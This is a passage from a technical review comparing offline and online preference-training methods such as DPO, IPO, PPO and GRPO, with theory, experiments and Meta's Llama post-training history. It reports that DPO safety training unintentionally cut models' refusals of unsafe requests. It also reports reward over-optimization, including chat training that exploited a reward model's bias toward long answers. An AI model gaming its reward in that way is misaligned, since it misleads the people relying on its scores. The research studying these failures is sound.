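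ORPO's results conflict more sharply. It came last on AlpacaEval 2 in *RainbowPO*, near the top in the tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues, and first among Li's 20 methods. The two-stage redesign explains its high rank in Gorbatovski's tests. In Li's experiment, SFT alone reached 54.4% and beat DPO by 5 points, so ORPO may have come first because of its SFT term. The same term would hurt performance in *RainbowPO*'s set-up, where the starting model had already had extensive post-training and adding an SFT loss lowered win rates.

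The studies largely agree that properly tuned DPO scores at or near the top in mathematics and a few points behind the best variant in chat. No variant beats it consistently across models and tasks. KTO scores below DPO in most of these tests, but every method was trained on preference pairs, so the tests don't measure KTO's main advantage, its ability to learn from ratings of single responses.

The largest models in any of these experiments, Phi-3 Medium and Qwen2.5 14B, have 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is almost 30 times as large. The gap in mathematics performance between pairwise and pointwise losses was unclear at 7B but clear at 14B, and nobody has published a comparison showing how it changes at the size of a frontier model.

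## Theory and diagnostic tests of what offline training gets wrong

The losses in these comparisons share limits that tuning cannot remove. They use a fixed set of answers, and most depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Several groups have worked out what can go wrong as a result, using theorems about idealized models and small experiments that each isolate one fault.

### Where the chosen answer's probability goes

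As the worked example showed, both answers in a pair can become less likely without any change in DPO's loss. Lambert gives the example of a DPO run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, in which the margin widens although the chosen answers' log-probability can drift down. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss has no term that controls which ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible one-word answers, and the only pair marks "No" as better than "Never":

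| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 88% | 4% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Displaced result | 23% | 1% | 76% | 0.58 |

In both results "No" is about 25 times as likely as "Never", so they have the same loss.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

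Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by each token's own list of numbers to get that token's score. Suppose these lists have only two entries, with (3, 1) for "No", (4, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". Training on the pair pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 2). Moving it by this amount changes the score of "Never" by −6, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +5. Half that movement is enough to turn the first row of the table into the last. "No" and "Never" have much in common, but the subtraction removes it, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

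Training also adjusts the tokens' unembedding vectors, which helps raise the chosen token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-token answers, the chosen token would never lose probability if the hidden embedding stayed fixed.

They tested this by training three models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its steepest drop. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points. This gain was temporary, and after 100 steps most of the probability had gone to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which mean the same as the chosen answer. IPO produced a similar drop, from 88% to 1%, and "Yes" gained again, so IPO's different loss curve did not prevent the effect.

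### Safety training that reduced refusals

A second experiment had more serious results. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a refusal counted as better than a non-refusal. But the models already refused often, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one.

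One pass of DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals of held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Most of the preference pairs set one refusal against another, such as "No" against "Never", and training the model to prefer one over the other moved probability to harmful answers. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, ten times Zephyr's and the highest at which training remained stable, so the drop in refusals may be larger than in a typical run. Razin and colleagues don't claim that this displacement of probability happens everywhere, and they note that DPO's success in general chat training suggests it is often benign there.

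They compared two remedies. One adds an SFT term to the loss to hold up the chosen answer's probability, as CPO does and as Meta later did for Llama 3. The other removes pairs whose answers are too similar inside the model. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

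A high score predicted displacement in tests on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. Higher scores always came with a larger drop in the log-probability of the chosen answers, and at the lowest scores that log-probability rose. An earlier explanation was based on the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that number did not predict displacement.

In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, about 18 of 370, raised refusals further. Changing the loss can therefore limit the damage, but it cannot add the contrast missing from a pair in which both responses are refusals.

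Forcing up the chosen answer's probability is not always right either. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best answer is missing from the data. Three answers lie on a line in the model's features, each with a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only the first two. If the second is preferred, training moves the model along the line, and one unit of movement changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. Both answers in the data become less likely, while the unseen third answer becomes more likely. The same mechanism favoured "Yes" above, but here the extrapolation leads to a better answer.

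### Coverage of the possible answers

Song and colleagues also prove a more general result about when such extrapolation is safe. It concerns coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers that a trained model might give. Their strong condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every answer and for every policy that training could produce. The weaker condition, local coverage, requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

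The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry with bounded rewards, and that the answers in the data come from the reference model. It also assumes that the learned reward, implicit or explicit, has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers. Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable value of the RLHF objective is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, neither DPO nor IPO has a guarantee. RLHF has a guarantee of the same form under local coverage alone.

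A case with three answers shows why the DPO loss alone may not keep a policy close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the first two answers 50% each and never gives the third, and the first two are equally good. A policy that gives them 45%, 45% and 10% has the same DPO loss as the reference model, because the ratio of the first two is unchanged. Its implicit rewards for those two answers are off by only about 0.01 at $\beta = 0.1$. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective that DPO is meant to optimize.

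RLHF measures the penalty on the policy's own answers, so it would detect the third answer. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy can gain at most $2R$ in reward over the reference model, so its penalty cannot exceed $2R$ and its divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. Without this bound, the reward model could give the third answer an unlimited score, and RLHF would fail in the same way.

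A language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is never literally infinite. If the third answer had a reference probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 1.1. Global coverage then holds formally, but with an enormous $C$. There are about $10^{94}$ answers of exactly 20 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least that large if training could concentrate the policy on any one of them. RLHF's constant can also be large, because a moderate average divergence still allows extreme ratios for single answers. The theorem shows that the methods' guarantees differ, but not how large the difference is in practice. It also shows that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition, but not that DPO training would find it.

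Raheja and Pochhi state the condition for RLHF more loosely in their survey, as coverage of the optimal policy alone. Song and colleagues did not prove that this coverage is enough, and they conjecture that it is not enough for standard RLHF.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new answers from the current model. It needs no labels for these answers and no reward model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO had a higher win rate on summaries.

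No new formula for the offline part could replace the new samples, because the penalty is an average over the current model's answers, which a fixed dataset does not contain.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

The classic argument for a KL penalty was that a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training a second reward model on its labels. Optimizing too hard against the second model's scores can lower the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid this problem.

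Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that win rates first rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference model. The group, which overlaps with the one behind DPO, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the results with human summaries. With a weak constraint (small $\beta$), the largest models were often at their best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

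A formula from Gao and colleagues' work describes the pattern. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. This fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the hump more strongly than the exact formula.

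The usual training statistics did not reveal the peak. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the loss. The loss depends only on $\beta$ times the gap, so a gap of 4 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 40 at $\beta = 0.01$ both give a loss of 0.51. Runs with almost identical loss curves can therefore differ several-fold in their divergence from the reference model.

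Kruzhilov also shows that lowering $\beta$ does not always let the model drift further, although the formula for the optimum suggests it should. The gradient contains $\beta$ as a factor, so at a fixed learning rate a very small value barely trains the model. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the divergence per token rose from 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$ to 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, but stayed close to zero at the smallest values. These runs used plain gradient descent. The more common AdamW optimizer partly hides the effect until $\beta$ is very small. Kruzhilov's rescaled loss makes it easier to tune $\beta$'s effect on the optimum separately from its effect on the gradient, without changing the optimum itself.

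Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization in direct methods to the small number of comparisons relative to the number of possible answers. For example, if a dataset has one verdict that A beats B and one that B beats A, and the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. A policy that gives A and B 49% each and C 2% therefore has the same loss as one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%. In a small artificial task with a single preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

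Some changes to the loss reduce the problem. IPO over-optimized less, in line with its inventors' argument about near-certain preferences, and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. A length penalty shifted the curve but did not remove the hump. The example with A, B and C, however, holds for any loss that depends only on the gap between two answers. Stopping training early, based on the measured quality of new outputs, is a practical safeguard. Generating new answers during training helps only if something scores them reliably, since Gao and colleagues found over-optimization in online reinforcement learning too.

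### A model that cannot represent the true reward

DPO's derivation also assumes that the model can represent any policy, including the optimal one, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can break DPO's equivalence with RLHF even with unlimited, noise-free data and perfect optimization. An estimator is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

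Every setting of the network's weights corresponds to one implicit reward function. If the true reward is not among these functions, DPO fits the closest one, as measured by a distance that depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the dataset. RLHF instead searches for the weights that maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make A more likely only by making B less likely. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely. With $\beta = 10$, the outcomes are:

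| Training | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, only A against C | +0.10 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 |
| DPO, only A against B | −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 |

The comparisons of A with C correctly show that A is better. To fit them, DPO has to raise $\theta$, which lowers the probability of B, the best answer, and the mean reward falls below its starting value. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, $\theta$ is about −0.04, close to the RLHF solution, so in this example the harm requires unbalanced data.

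Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO fails even though global coverage holds with $C = 3$, since the reference model gives every answer a probability of one third. This does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate. That assumption can't hold here because the model has only one parameter.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the network cannot represent, so this part no longer distorts the weights. A penalty restricts them to adjustments that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. Training remains offline, so changing the loss alone can in principle correct misspecification. However, the proof holds for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model, and users of DPO commonly set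 $\beta$ to 0.1 or less. The added numbers also provide no information about answers outside the dataset.

In their main test, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO in the first comparison is much larger than the differences between losses in most of the controlled comparisons, and it needs replication by a group that tunes both methods equally. The experiments also did not include RLHF, the method whose solution AuxDPO is designed to recover, so they do not show how much of DPO's shortfall on a real language model comes from misspecification.

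## Experiments comparing offline with online training

Researchers usually compare DPO with PPO or GRPO to measure what a model loses by training offline, but this changes several things at once. For example, Li's 8.9-point gap between GRPO and DPO comes from both a different loss and more recently generated answers. A third factor is the reward signal, the judgment of which answers are better, which can come from a person, a reward model or a program that checks the result.

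DPO's loss works on any preference pairs, regardless of where the answers came from, so researchers can train on newer answers from the model without changing the loss. In iterative DPO, they train on a full set of pairs, generate new answers with the resulting model, label those and train again. Semi-online DPO generates new answers more often, after a set number of updates, and online DPO does so at every update. A reward model or an automatic check normally labels the answers, so these versions lose much of DPO's simplicity, though they still don't need PPO's critic.

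### PPO against DPO in safety, dialogue and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, made an early case for PPO. The group trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset. After PPO, 99.5% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% after DPO. DPO did worse largely because the dataset's answers were unlike the model's own. An extra round of SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, with a reward model labelling the model's own answers, reached 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three, though PPO's answers were still clearly more helpful.

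The differences were smaller in general dialogue. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO won 36% of comparisons against iterative DPO and lost 28%.

The largest gaps were in programming, where Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests. APPS scores are the percentage of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests.

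| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO, offline | | | 0.0 |
| DPO, iterative | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0 | 1.1 | |
| PPO, improved version | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

Test cases supplied both PPO's reward and the labels for iterative DPO, so a poor reward model cannot explain the gap. On APPS, however, the basic version of PPO did far worse than iterative DPO, and testing only that version would have led to the opposite conclusion. Rescaling PPO's advantage estimates alone put it ahead, at 38.1% on the introductory problems and 4.6% on the competition ones. Much larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy produced the rest of the gain. Model size also mattered, since at 7 billion parameters even the improved PPO did no better than SFT on APPS.

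Offline DPO scored zero on CodeContests because the training run failed, leaving a model that wrote meaningless snippets of code. The model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than programs it had written itself. The score shows that offline DPO can fail badly when trained on answers the model didn't write, but it is a poor estimate of how far DPO trails PPO when training works.

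### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

The gap was much smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a broader test by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The researchers started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, changed one part of the training at a time, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model's average was 56.8.

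"Unpacking DPO and PPO" first tested DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the models' average benchmark scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. It then compared DPO with PPO on five of these datasets. DPO trained directly on the labelled pairs, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and prompts from the same dataset. PPO did better on all five, but by only 0.7 points on average, so the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

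PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO was ahead by 12.1 points. On the other four, DPO was slightly ahead on average. In coding, DPO lowered the starting model's score on three of the five datasets and PPO on none, so PPO's lead came partly from DPO making the model worse. Models trained with PPO were also more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem.

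Ivison and colleagues next replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When used to pick the best of 16 answers, the larger model raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But when used as the reward in PPO, it raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a gain from 53% to 58% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The GSM8K score reached 62% when the training prompts came from GSM8K itself. A broader mix with more mathematics and coding prompts did not improve the overall average.

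### When fresh answers help

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the age of the answers they train on, so we can't tell from these studies which difference caused the gap. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) kept the loss and the reward model fixed and varied the age of the answers. In their main tests, the model wrote between 64 and 256 answers at a time, then trained on them in groups of 64. With the larger batches, the later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model.

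The researchers designed three tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length. When the best answers were very short, and therefore unlike the model's usual ones, PPO learned faster from fresher answers. The advantage grew when most of the labelled data was also unlike the model's own output. When the target was the average length of existing answers, freshness made almost no difference, because the model hardly had to change. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, gave similar results. REINFORCE also did better with fresher answers on an ordinary preference dataset, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

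Reusing the same answers for several updates was less harmful than one might expect. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of outdated answers. A method that imitated the best sampled answers improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more.

Tajwar and colleagues also trained DPO on-policy, using fresh answers sampled from the model during training. On the two tasks that required the model to change a lot, on-policy DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO. They attribute this to sampling, which adds answers the dataset lacks, combined with DPO's loss, which strongly lowers the probability of the worse answer in each pair. They caution that on-policy DPO would not always beat PPO. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit people credit to reinforcement learning comes from training on fresh answers.

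### Five explanations that Google DeepMind tested

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of the gap. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training on four preference datasets, mostly with 770-million-parameter models. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and labelled the offline pairs directly. Online training relied on a smaller preference model trained on those labels, so its reward signal was worse.

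Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The group had searched over settings for offline training only, which makes the result stronger. They then tested five possible explanations:

| Proposed cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Train offline on all the answers from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
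| The offline answers are too poor | Use answers from the final online model | Barely better than SFT |
| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy with win rate | No clear relation |
| The loss contrasts two answers | Train only on the winning answers | Gap remained on most datasets |
| The models are too small | Use models of up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

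The random-order test shows the difference between freshness and coverage. Offline training on the saved answers in their original order repeats the online run exactly. Fully shuffling the answers removed most of the benefit of online training, even though the answers and labels were the same. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

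Training on the shuffled data did match online training when the model learned only from winning answers, and it came closer to matching in larger models. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap with other losses and in larger models.

The answers from the final online model had a high win rate, but training the original model on them hardly helped. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, the starting point for training. Tang and colleagues conclude that training data should be close to what the model currently generates, and that a large difference in quality between the two answers doesn't make up for data that isn't.

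Offline models learned to rank 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online models ended below 50%, yet they wrote better answers. In online training, the answers change as the model improves, so the model isn't trained to rank a fixed set of pairs.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

These results are puzzling because the reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so its labels on new answers contain no new human judgement. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution under idealized conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model and policy that can represent the same reward functions.

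To see why practice differs, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO's loss and the same settings for both the offline and online versions. Offline DPO used the human preference pairs. For the online version, the starting model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the human pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became the new pair. The model generated new summaries only once, so this is one round of iterative DPO by the definitions above. Its win rate, with GPT-4o as judge, was still about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's.

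A second pass of offline training did not close the gap, and the online step also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues used the same penalty for drift in both versions, so a weaker penalty in offline training could not explain the difference. They accept that the coverage problem described by Song and colleagues contributes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online step did not help much.

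Their preferred explanation is that recognizing a good answer is often simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires the right decision at every junction. If the rule for judging summaries is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few pairs, and further training can then use that model to produce a policy. This restricts the search to policies that do well under some simple rule, whereas offline DPO has to find the policy directly among many more possibilities.

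DPO's implicit reward is built from the probabilities of single tokens, each of which has to reflect how well the text could continue from there, so learning it is closer to learning to generate good text than to learning to judge it. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards from models of the same size. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that summaries are fairly easy to judge.

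If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler, and the online step then added only about 1 percentage point to the win rate. They next made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. A model can compute that score only if it knows the reference text. The online step then brought no gain, though further offline training improved the score slightly.

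Both results fit the theory but could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. With ROUGE-L, the learned reward model may have been too inaccurate to help. The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough human data, but the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes the group tried. The theory plausibly explains the benefit, but its support so far comes mainly from experiments on summarization.

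### DPO with refreshed answers against GRPO

None of this shows that the loss has to change. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested whether it does in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) by varying the loss and the freshness of the training data separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, and on real chat prompts, where a reward model scored the answers. Within each task, every method used the same source of reward. The starting model wrote all the answers for offline DPO, so even that data was on-policy at first.

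The table gives accuracy for mathematics and scores assigned by GPT-4o for chat. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, used newly generated answers at every update.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
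| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the answers during training raised DPO's Math500 score by about 5 points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points, well within the uncertainty. In chat, GRPO did worse than online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and better on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough in mathematics but made chat training unstable. Semi-online training is also easier to run on many machines, because they can generate the answers for a whole interval in parallel.

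Further changes to the loss made little difference once training used newly generated answers. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, combining the DPO and GRPO losses, and adding an SFT term. None of these changes clearly helped in mathematics. The SFT term had little to correct because the chosen answers lost little probability in these runs.

The chat scores need more caution than the mathematics scores. Online DPO had an 83.1% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers with its own. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be that much more useful than GPT-4 Turbo, and the group found that training exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. The same chat training lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard,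 so adding a checkable reward prevented the drop in the mathematics score.

The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of fresh answers, because in some runs the group updated the reference model along with the answers. Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point. Without this update, answers in mathematics could become very short and accuracy fell. The reported errors measure variation between sampled answers, not between repeated training runs. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the prompts did not ask for the long separate reasoning that later models write before answering.

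### What each comparison held constant

| Comparison | Loss | Freshness | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, PPO and iterative DPO in code | Different | Different | Same test cases |
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Different | Different | Same pairs, but PPO used a reward model trained on them |
| Tajwar and colleagues, batch sizes | Same | Different | Same reward |
| Tang and colleagues | Same | Different | Online labels from a model trained on the offline labels |
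| Swamy and colleagues | Same | Different | Online labels from a model trained on the human labels |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline and online DPO | Same | Different | Same |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO | Different | Same | Same |

In the four studies that varied the freshness of the answers but kept the loss the same, fresher answers usually helped, even when an imperfect model labeled them. Only the comparison in the last row isolates the effect of the loss, which was small. It covers only DPO and GRPO, so differences between other losses could be larger.

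The results of Xu and colleagues still seem to conflict with those of Lanchantin and colleagues, since iterative DPO failed in code even with answers labelled using test cases. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems that the model could not solve, whereas on APPS Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen answer. Their pairs for the hardest problems therefore contrasted somebody else's solution with the model's own failures. Xu and colleagues also generated new answers less often. Either difference could have hurt DPO, as could the difficulty of the task.

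Skipping unsolved problems also has a drawback: under either online DPO or GRPO, a model gets no training signal from a prompt if it never finds a correct answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that off-policy data can teach behaviour that the model would not yet reliably produce on its own. This is one reason for developers to combine off-policy and on-policy data.

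### Evidence from 2026

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) supports, in theory, the view that the loss is secondary. It shows that online DPO is equivalent to repeatedly refitting a reward model to all the comparisons so far and taking the best policy for that model. The equivalence requires the same data, matching sets of possible rewards and policies, and exact optimization, so practical training runs of the two methods may still produce different results.

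*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) varies only the judge and the rule for selecting pairs in online DPO, keeping the prompts, starting model and training budget fixed. The title refers to selecting pairs at random, which suggests that more elaborate selection adds little once the model is learning from its own recent answers.

*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) found only a tiny advantage for online training. GRPO scored 0.0021 higher than an offline combination of DPO and the ordinary SFT loss. In the closest available comparison, adding DPO to the SFT loss had raised the score by 0.0007, which is below the company's threshold for a meaningful difference. The paper lists repeated runs and a better-matched baseline as future work, so neither difference can yet be attributed to the training method.

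## Meta's changes of method from Llama 2 to its 2026 models

The largest model in the experiments comparing DPO with PPO had 34 billion parameters. In 2024 Meta chose DPO over PPO for a model with 405 billion parameters and published its reasons, but less than a year later it had moved most of its post-training back to online reinforcement learning.

| Model | Date | Post-training methods that Meta disclosed |
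|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO |
| Llama 3, first release | April 2024 | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO, DPO |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Reinforcement learning |

### Rejection sampling and PPO in Llama 2

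After SFT, Meta put Llama 2 through several rounds of RLHF with two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, according to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Much of this training used rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. The model generates $K$ answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers with ordinary SFT.

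The gain from extra samples shrinks quickly. If the scores of a model's answers follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is about 2.0 above. Rejection sampling limits drift without a penalty term. Picking one of $K$ samples makes any answer at most $K$ times as likely as it was under the original model, so the KL divergence of the selected answers from that model is at most $\log K$, or 3.4 for 30 samples. To move further, developers fine-tune on the selected answers and sample again from the improved model.

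Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2. The online notes *Llama Series* report that Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, then applied PPO to the resulting model before sampling again. DPO had appeared only two months before Llama 2's release, probably too late for Meta to consider it.

For the first Llama 3 models, in April 2024, Meta kept Llama 2's methods and added only DPO. Most of the improvement came from cleaning the data, according to Interconnects' *Llama 3*. Three months later, Meta had dropped PPO.

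### One round of Llama 3's post-training

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 405B in six rounds. Each round began with annotators holding conversations with Meta's newest models, two of which answered each prompt. The annotators marked the better answer and rated on a four-level scale how much better it was. They could also improve the chosen answer by editing it or giving the model feedback, which produced a third answer ranked above the other two. Meta discarded pairs with either of the two weakest ratings. About 82% of the comparisons came from general English conversation, 7% from coding and 6% from reasoning and tool use.

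Meta then trained a reward model on all the preference data it had collected. For rejection sampling, it usually took the best model from the previous round or the best one for a particular skill. That model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one.

Meta added the winning answers to the SFT data, along with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on this mix for 8,500 to 9,000 steps, then applied DPO. Each round of SFT started again from the pretrained model, so improvements carried over from one round to the next mainly through the data that earlier models had helped produce. Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings at the reward-modelling, SFT and DPO stages.

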